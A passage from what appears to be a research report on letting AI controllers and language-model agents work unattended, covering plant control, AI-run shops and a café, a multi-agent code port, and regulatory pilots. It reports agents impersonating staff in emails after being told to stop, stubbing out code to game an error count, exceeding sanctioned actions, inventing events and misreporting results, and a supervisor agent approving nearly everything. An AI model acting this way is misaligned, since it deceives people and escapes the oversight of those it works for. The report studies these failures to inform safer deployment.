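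That is far below 40%, but Evonik measured the daily steam consumption of a distillation process, while Yokogawa counted only the steam used to hold a liquid level. So the two percentages don't show how much more direct control saves than advice. Evonik is developing an automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, which would move it from advice to direct control, as Yokkaichi did at the start of 2022.

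### Google's data centres

Google made the same change earlier, partly because its staff asked for it. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which changed the settings itself.

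Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. It ran in the cloud and sent its instructions to the data centre over a network.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The AI discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against constraints the operators had defined, and the data centre's local controls then checked the instructions against their own constraints. Monitoring was continuous, and the cloud system and the building stayed in constant communication. If the AI violated a constraint, control moved automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The ordinary on-site rules served as a backup, and a human command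 always overrode the AI.

At launch, the cooling system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had before AI control. After nine months the improvement was around 30%. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings from the earlier recommendation system at around 40%, so handing over control did not obviously save more. Gamble and Gao say they kept the AI within a narrower operating range for safety and accepted smaller savings. The published results come from Google itself and end in July 2018.

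There is some doubt about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) won't count it as such without a public primary source showing that the system wasn't an ordinary predictive controller. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the data-centre one, which is fairly good evidence that the data-centre system used reinforcement learning too. The distinction matters little for unattended operation, because either way the system worked from learned predictions within a fixed set of actions.

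### Two building sites with the AI on every other day

The follow-up by Luo and colleagues is the best measured of these cases. The researchers worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to let a learned controller run the cooling plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's own rule-based controller ran on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and crowds. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

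The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the baseline was better than the controls in an average building. These savings are much smaller than Google's 30% or Yokogawa's 40%. The careful trial design makes them more believable, although the companies that built the system also did the measuring.

At each five-minute step the controller had twelve things it could change, such as chiller temperatures and the number of pumps running. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed all 59 limits on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 further limits, which covered readings such as water temperature. For a reading that had to stay below a limit u, a combination survived only if

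μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ measures how much they disagree, and α, set to 1, decides how much the disagreement counts. The more the networks disagreed, the further the controller had to stay from the limit. It could guarantee the 59 limits on its own actions, but it could only predict the other 24, and both the AI and Trane's rules sometimes broke those.

The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was wrong but had never had to list every wrong situation in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, while others banned actions that were routine under Trane's rules. Anyone setting operating limits for an unattended plant should expect the same problems, and preferably find them before the AI first runs it alone.

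The controller also learned to compensate for a bad sensor. A thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the pipe. This saves energy if the supply thermometer is right, but if it had been reading low, the actual temperature would have exceeded the limit while the records showed compliance.

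Two features of the trial would trouble a ship inspector. The researchers retrained the controller every day on the latest data, so it changed slightly from day to day. In about 5% of its decisions, it also deliberately tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. Both features helped it improve without a simulator. An owner leaving it unattended overnight could reasonably freeze the model and turn the experiments off, though this would reduce the savings.

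Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also remove the AI by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. The Great Lakes water policy also leaves the restart decision to a person.

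### Hands-off or absent?

MIT Technology Review wrote that Google's algorithm was managing the cooling "all by itself", while Gamble and Gao described the same system as under the "expert supervision" of data-centre operators. Both descriptions can be true, because operators can stop adjusting the controls long before they are allowed to stop supervising the system.

| Site | What ran the equipment before | Who watched the AI | What takes over if the AI stops |
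| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yokkaichi column | Operators, by hand | Operators on duty | Operators, by hand |
| Google data centres | On-site rules, later with AI recommendations that operators carried out | Data-centre operators | On-site rules |
| Two building sites | Trane's rules | Trane and the research team | Trane's rules |

Luo and colleagues don't say whether anyone was on duty at the building sites at night. Trane's rules could run the equipment without an operator, so the AI may well have run it on some nights with nobody nearby. On those nights, it would have been replacing other software rather than night-shift workers.

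The last column of the table matters most for unattended operation. Google's cooling could go back to rules that need no one present, and the refrigerated food store could go back to its thermostat. At Yokkaichi, staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, but in normal operation a person adjusted those two valves every 15 minutes. If the operators were not there, the distillation column would have neither supervision nor a fallback, so the company would need an automatic way to hold it steady or shut it down.

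Taking over from the controller gets harder with time. An operator who set the valves by hand every day in 2021 could take over easily in 2022, but after four years of automatic control, some of the people on shift may never have set them by hand.

None of these accounts describes the controller calling a person who was off site. The companies had little reason to build that feature, because somebody was already watching.

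### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on this kind of system, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This report calls it the CISA guidance, after the American cybersecurity agency listed first. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

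It advises operators to "limit active control" of such equipment by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. It does not ban such control, but the agencies worry that when an AI acts directly on a process, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest using safety thresholds and independent sensors to create points where a human can step in. An unattended plant could include such points, but their value would depend on how quickly someone responded.

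CISA and its partners hold that humans are ultimately responsible for preventing physical harm, whatever tools they use. They advise that every process involving AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that the operator should set in advance the performance level at which it does so. The plant's safety procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass it. Yokkaichi fits this advice well while it is staffed. Sakura's rule was that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier", and the interlocks and shutdown equipment did not depend on the model.

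The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which is a weakness of Yokkaichi's fallback. The guidance prefers arrangements that send data out of the plant without giving an outside system a permanent way in. Google's 2018 design fits this less well, because its cloud system sent instructions into the building every five minutes. Checking each instruction locally reduces the risk of an attack, but an attacker who controlled the cloud system could still have sent any instruction the local limits allowed.

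The agencies are firmest about language models, which can produce plausible but false information. Their guidance says these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. It places predictive models close to the equipment and language models mostly in business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. An AI agent running the food store's compressors would be well outside that pattern, even if a thermostat and a separate alarm handled the safety decisions.

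## How have language-model agents done when left to work alone?

AI agents have run several small businesses since 2025, and people had to correct the agent's mistakes in every one. Agents have done better on long software projects, where tests catch many errors and engineers can undo a bad change. Factories mostly use them to advise staff and coordinate work. As with the learned controllers, much of the evidence comes from companies that build or sell the systems, although the two companies behind the business experiments have published many embarrassing details.

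### An office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let one of Anthropic's Claude language models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, models are less useful to the economy if they can't work for days or weeks without human intervention, and a shop was a reasonable first test of whether they could.

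The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on the office messaging service. It could search the web and change prices at the checkout, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

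Humans did all the physical work. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real email, so its messages never reached an outside company.

The shop lost money. The biggest loss came when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

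One of its errors lasted overnight. On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. In the morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes of a meeting with security that never took place, told staff that it had all been an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

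The agent tried to contact a human, as an agent on a night shift should, but only after people had challenged it. Its emails were about its own confusion and contained no information about the stock.

### A manager agent that approved almost everything

By December 2025 the shop rarely had a loss-making week, and it had grown to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the account of the second phase, describes several overlapping changes, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. The agent ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for an item, compare prices in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic still didn't let it pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything.

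Forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, added as chief executive, helped much less. It set sales targets, and the first agent needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive, and notes that the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model.

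The chief executive was meant to be a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, but it approved eight of every nine requests. This is a warning for anyone who plans to have one agent supervise another overnight.

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night, drifting from sales into "eternal transcendence". In one message, the agent acting as chief executive celebrated nearly thirteen hours of this and claimed $527 of business and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". These are probably the clearest recorded cases of an AI agent at work with nobody watching. Stricter instructions eventually stopped the chats, which did little harm, partly because neither agent could spend money without a human. A refrigerated store that gave its agent a company card would have less protection.

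The agents nearly carried out several bad ideas before a bystander stepped in. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a January delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. The agents didn't ask a human to decide any of these matters. People caught the mistakes because they happened to be reading the messages, which nobody would have been doing at night.

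Anthropic's employees were friendly customers, even when they tried to trick the agent. The company later handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who were less gentle. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, and the business went bankrupt.

### A store and a café with human staff

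In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, and told it to run a retail business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The agent chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired two people to work there. Early on, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The agent estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Half of that would cover the $7,500 monthly rent.

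The store's first dismissal, in August, is better evidence about unattended work than its accounts are. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It issued warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs eventually asked the agent to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. The agent recommended dismissal only after this request, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

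Unlike a thermostat, which applies its rule every time the temperature crosses the limit, an agent that keeps a rule in its notes applies it only if it looks the rule up, and this agent went months without doing so. Separate software should therefore enforce the operating limits that matter overnight by blocking the forbidden action, with the agent's notes serving as a reminder at most.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company as saying that the agent ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling,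 it bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers.

Those errors wasted money. In a more serious one, the agent emailed officials at the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that the officials would reply faster to a human. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the company told the agent to stop, and that it then did the same thing under a different colleague's name. An email account that could send only under the agent's own name might have prevented this.

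An early report in Daily Sabah put the café's sales at over $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending had gone on one-off setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the AI model's fees matched or exceeded the takings. A human manager might also have struggled with a new café in that location, so the losses are weaker evidence about the agent than the emails are.

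| Business | Model | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocked; played the wholesaler | Lost money over about a month |
| Office shop, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Restocked; checked purchases; stopped bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 |
| San Francisco store | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worked in the store; reviewed and carried out the dismissal | No profit by August 2026 |
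| Stockholm café | Google's Gemini | Made and served coffee; corrected orders | Fewer than ten purchases on most days by November 2026 |

Agents make most of the daily decisions in these businesses, which Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). But Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone, and the founders wrote on their blog that they were monitoring every interaction. The experiments are useful here because they were meant to expose failures, though they are closer to a demonstration period than to unattended operation.

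### Eleven days of agents writing code

Agents have also worked for days at a time on a large software project. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had copies of Claude translate Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted to switch because Rust rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and that a small team would have needed a full year to translate it. He also discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the job.

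The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

The reviewers ran on Claude, like the shop's chief executive, but they caught real bugs, including code that would have freed the same memory twice. Their narrower job probably helped, since they were looking for faults and had no customers to please. The project also had a check that didn't depend on any model's opinion, which was Bun's existing tests. These contain about a million assertions (statements that must hold true when the program runs) and work whichever language Bun is written in.

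Sumner supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output, looking for problems and having Claude change the workflow when he found one. Before the full run, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work with commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands.

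Sumner had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, or turn into something a computer can run. Some of them replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which lowered the error count but left less of the program working. He noticed and added a rule for the reviewers, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. In a plant, an agent told to keep a cold store free of alarms could take a similar shortcut by raising the alarm threshold, and no one would notice until morning.

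The agents worked at night. Sumner published an hourly log of the 6,502 changes they recorded, and 960 of those fall between midnight and 6 a.m. on 6 May, though the log doesn't record whether Sumner was awake. The agents started on about 16,000 compiler errors at 00:40 that night, a stage that took about 12 hours according to an estimate in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

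Some of Bun's tests fill the disk or start thousands of processes at once. Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap the memory and processing power that the tests could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Such a crash stops every agent on the machine, so none of them can phone anyone. An unattended site needs something outside the agent's computer to detect when the agent has stopped responding, much as the ship's second alarm sounds when the first loses power.

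The port seems to have held up. Two days after the first full round of automated tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and the port eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Anthropic began shipping it in June inside Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public, which supports the claim that it shipped. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, which is a good sign for a rewrite, but he did the rewrite himself and so isn't an independent source.

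When the port went wrong, engineers could restore an earlier version of the code, and a bad night wasted only computing time. A mistake in the food store could spoil food. The store also has no tests like Bun's. Its nearest equivalent is a thermometer, which shows the effect of a bad decision only after the room has started to warm up.

### What experienced users stop approving

Most people who use coding agents supervise them much more closely. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the study. By default, users have to approve each action. New users turn off this requirement completely in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share is over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the study.

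According to the same summary, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. The two trends fit together if users check every step at first and later watch for trouble and step in to stop it, as the operators at Yokkaichi did. Some of the increase in automatic approval may have little to do with trust, because users also learn over time how to set up the product to their liking.

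A switch works for these users because they are at the keyboard. Half of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between one user message and the next, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Sumner's port shows that much longer runs were possible by May, but the study provides almost no evidence about what happens when the user is away. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 more sessions, up to April 2026, and those were interactive too.

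Anthropic concludes that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It may be right about coding, but it also sells the models. Users interrupt nearly twice as often once they know the product well, so they have presumably seen it do things they wanted to stop.

### Reliability over a shift

Some of the evidence for an overhang comes from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR gives agents a range of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

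This figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, as the Anthropic study points out. An agent might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, or spend all night on it and fail.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for a night shift. METR's figures for an 80% success rate are more relevant, and the best of them in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. Suppose a night's work consisted of three tasks of that length, each with an 80% chance of success, and that one failure made no other failure more or less likely. The chance that all of them succeed is

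0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so about half the nights would contain at least one failure. This is probably a little pessimistic. METR's best 50% horizon at the time was at least 16 hours, so long tasks fail less often than simple multiplication predicts, although METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

Most night work is made of much smaller decisions. If an agent makes n independent decisions in a night and gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a night with no errors is

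pⁿ

An agent that makes 100 decisions a night, each with 99.9% reliability, has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes, so roughly one night in ten would include a mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, such as a defrost that starts too early. But an owner who wants to know how often the night will go wrong needs the error rate for the store's own decisions, which a time horizon doesn't provide.

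The agent at the food store would also spend most of a quiet night waiting, with perhaps ten minutes of real work in eight hours. Its main task would be to notice the one reading that matters. METR's tasks don't test this because they have a definite start and finish. Project Vend did to some extent, and the all-night chats suggest that an agent with nothing useful to do may not stay idle.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a figure from its own work on tasks closer in length to a work shift. The company has strong reasons to automate such tasks, but in September 2026 it reported that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. Some of the interventions may have been minor, and a few of the tasks might have succeeded without them.

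Besides failing at a task, an agent may do something nobody authorised. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that it had counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. About one run in twelve was affected, with an average of nearly two such actions in each. The rate may be different in a workplace, because it depends on the task and on what the agent can access. But an agent doing an ordinary job in a real business sent the Stockholm emails, which were also unsanctioned. The actions in the tests came in clusters, so an owner who finds one in the morning log has reason to look for others from the same night.

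### Factory agents mostly advise

Agents have taken on much less in factories. According to the trade publication TechTarget, they currently coordinate work, helping decide what needs attention, which technician to send, which part the job requires and when a person should review a recommendation. Older automation still controls the machines. This division of work is close to the one the CISA guidance recommends.

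TechTarget cites a 2026 qualitative study of industrial companies that helps explain the caution. Companies found it hard to verify what agents produce, partly because the same input can lead to different outputs. Agents also lacked plant-specific knowledge, and qualification standards were a barrier. Where a company couldn't yet show that an agent would work reliably in production, people kept checking the agent's output. The study is based on what companies say, so it can't measure how often agents fail, but it does show what the people responsible for plants want to see before they let agents work alone.

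Some suppliers propose having agents watch other agents. TheLoops, which the industrial-software firm IFS bought in 2025, describes a supervisor agent that checks whether the others follow their rules. TechTarget argues that a human still has to decide which rules matter and when an exception should stop the process. Judging by the office shop, the supervisor also shouldn't share the weaknesses of the agents under it.

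It could be sensible to have an agent handle only coordination at night. At the food store, the thermostat and timer could keep controlling the cooling while the agent read the alarms, looked up the compressor's repair history, found a supplier with the part and phoned the engineer with this information. If the agent failed, the repair might take longer, but the cooling would run as before. This arrangement would give up the savings from smarter control of the compressors, which some owners would find acceptable.

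Sight Machine (2026), which sells AI software to manufacturers, announced in April 2026 groups of agents that work around the clock. The agents start by analysing production and making recommendations to staff. As they prove reliable, a manufacturer can choose to let them control specific settings directly. Yokkaichi followed much the same order, with six months of advice before direct control, whereas Sight Machine was only previewing its product at a trade fair. Its announcement names no factory that has moved from advice to direct control. It also sets no number of months or rate of errors that would count as reliable, so each manufacturer would have to choose its own threshold.

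## Where have regulators let an AI move from supervised to unsupervised work?

Sight Machine left each factory to decide when to give the company's agents direct control. In a few other fields, a public authority has a say in that decision. Utah has agreed to let an AI renew prescriptions, European rules allow certified software to report normal chest X-rays by itself, and California issues permits for cars with no driver. All three schemes start with people checking the machine's work. California has gone furthest, with driverless taxis in daily service. In Utah, doctors were still checking every renewal seven months after the first pilot began.

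### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular state rules for companies that want to test an AI product. One of those companies is Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of the current medicine. The system checks this against a national prescription network, asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other drugs, and then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

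The stages are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft":

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
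3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI escalated.

Under the signed text, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients in total. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure and counts 192 permitted drugs. That averages 1.3 patients per drug, or somewhat more if patients renew several at once, so a rarely used drug could reach the second stage without a doctor having checked any of its renewals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

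The AI may not start a prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectables. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the pilot excludes pain-management drugs too, but this can't cover all painkillers, because ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list. The list also includes blood thinners and antidepressants, and a wrong renewal of these could do serious harm.

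The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it advances, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that "consistent safety" must come before the second stage. So 250 patients is a minimum, and officials decide whether the results are good enough for Doctronic to advance.

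### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, on the other 9%. Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious, but the state welcomed that caution in a new system.

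When the first doctor wanted more information about a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor seems to have reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise that rate. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

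If the 9% rate held in the third stage, doctors would want more information on about 90 of every 1,000 renewals. A 5–10% sample would include roughly five to nine of those. That is enough to notice if the rate is rising, but most of these renewals would never be reviewed.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This may well help patients, but the agreement rate measured before the tuning would be weaker evidence about the tuned system. TechTarget describes a commentary in which the law professor Michelle Mello warns of this kind of "scope creep", where a vendor changes a tool after approval and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did. Mello now sits on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare.

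### Reports, objections and withdrawal

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report giving the numbers of approvals and refusals, the rates at which doctors agreed with each, a random sample of cases and any complaints. It must also report any harm to health that it learns a renewal has caused, though the agreement sets no deadline for this. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end.

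About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

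Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state can also demand fuller reports and a plan to fix a problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan isn't good enough. The agreement otherwise runs for 12 months, until October 2026, and the state can extend it once, by up to a year.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The department won't be able to give that reason in the second stage, when patients may get the medicine before a doctor looks at the case.

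Utah changed the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers requiring access to patients' health records, and the later slides list stronger requirements on records and continuity of care. The slides also mention the removal of one drug from the list, though HealthDay, a health news service, reports two.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law also technically bars an AI from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends partly on the US Food and Drug Administration not intervening, and the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to.

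### A second agreement with a pass mark

In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots. One lets an app from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that prescriptions are reviewed before issue for the first 100 patients and weekly after issue for the next 400, followed by a monthly check of at least 10%. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot's 12 months run from the day the app becomes available to customers. Doctronic's 12 months started when its agreement was signed, so some of that time passed before launch.

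To advance, Nolla's AI must also agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss none of the "hard stops", the cases in which a patient doesn't qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state must then approve the move. Doctronic doesn't have to meet this test, and whether it would reach 95% depends on how agreement is defined. Its rate is 91% if only the first doctor's opinion counts and 97% if either doctor's approval is enough.

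The separate rule for hard stops is the better of the two because an average can hide one dangerous error among many easy cases. A food store would have the same problem if it scored its agent on the share of good defrosts. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the prescription reviews, so the company is no longer the only one checking its work.

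### Normal chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, software that reports on chest X-rays showing no abnormality. If ChestLink is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, it writes the final report and no radiologist looks at the image. It can't finalize any other report, so a radiologist reads the remaining X-rays as before.

Oxipit introduces ChestLink at each hospital in three steps. It first runs the software on the hospital's past X-rays to find out what share the software could have reported alone. The software then reports on new X-rays while Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check its reports. In the third step, it reports autonomously. The company and the hospital decide when to move to the next step, and no public official visits to approve the move.

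The certificate comes from a notified body, an organisation that a European government has authorised to assess medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. The notified body must approve significant changes to the device, and it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

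Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of them abnormal, and ChestLink correctly held back 1,090 of those (99.1%). The hospitals' routine reports had caught about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, though they did much better on critical findings.

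The same results look worse when we count only the X-rays that no human would read. ChestLink would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of those, about one in thirteen, were abnormal, including one with a critical abnormality. Someone deciding whether to leave a system unattended needs this error rate among the decisions it makes alone. The rate depends heavily on how many of the patients are ill. These were hospital patients, so it should be lower at a clinic where most people are healthy.

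The time saved was modest, since the 120 X-rays that ChestLink correctly cleared were 28% of the normal ones and 8% of the total. Most of the same researchers tested another company's software in 2024. The software could clear about a quarter of normal X-rays when set to catch 99.9% of abnormal ones, and just over half when set to catch 98%. The researchers also warned that when AI and radiologists missed similar numbers of findings, the AI's misses tended to be more serious.

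### California's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three permits for self-driving cars. The first lets a company test its cars on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over. The second allows tests with nobody at the wheel. For this permit, the company must keep a communication link to a remote operator, give the police a plan for dealing with the car, and certify that the car can drive itself under stated conditions. The third, for deployment, lets the company open its service to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

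The rules in force from 2018 set no minimum number of miles for moving between these stages. The company certified that its cars were safe and described its testing, and the DMV decided whether to approve the move. The DMV's 2025 draft rules would require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars.

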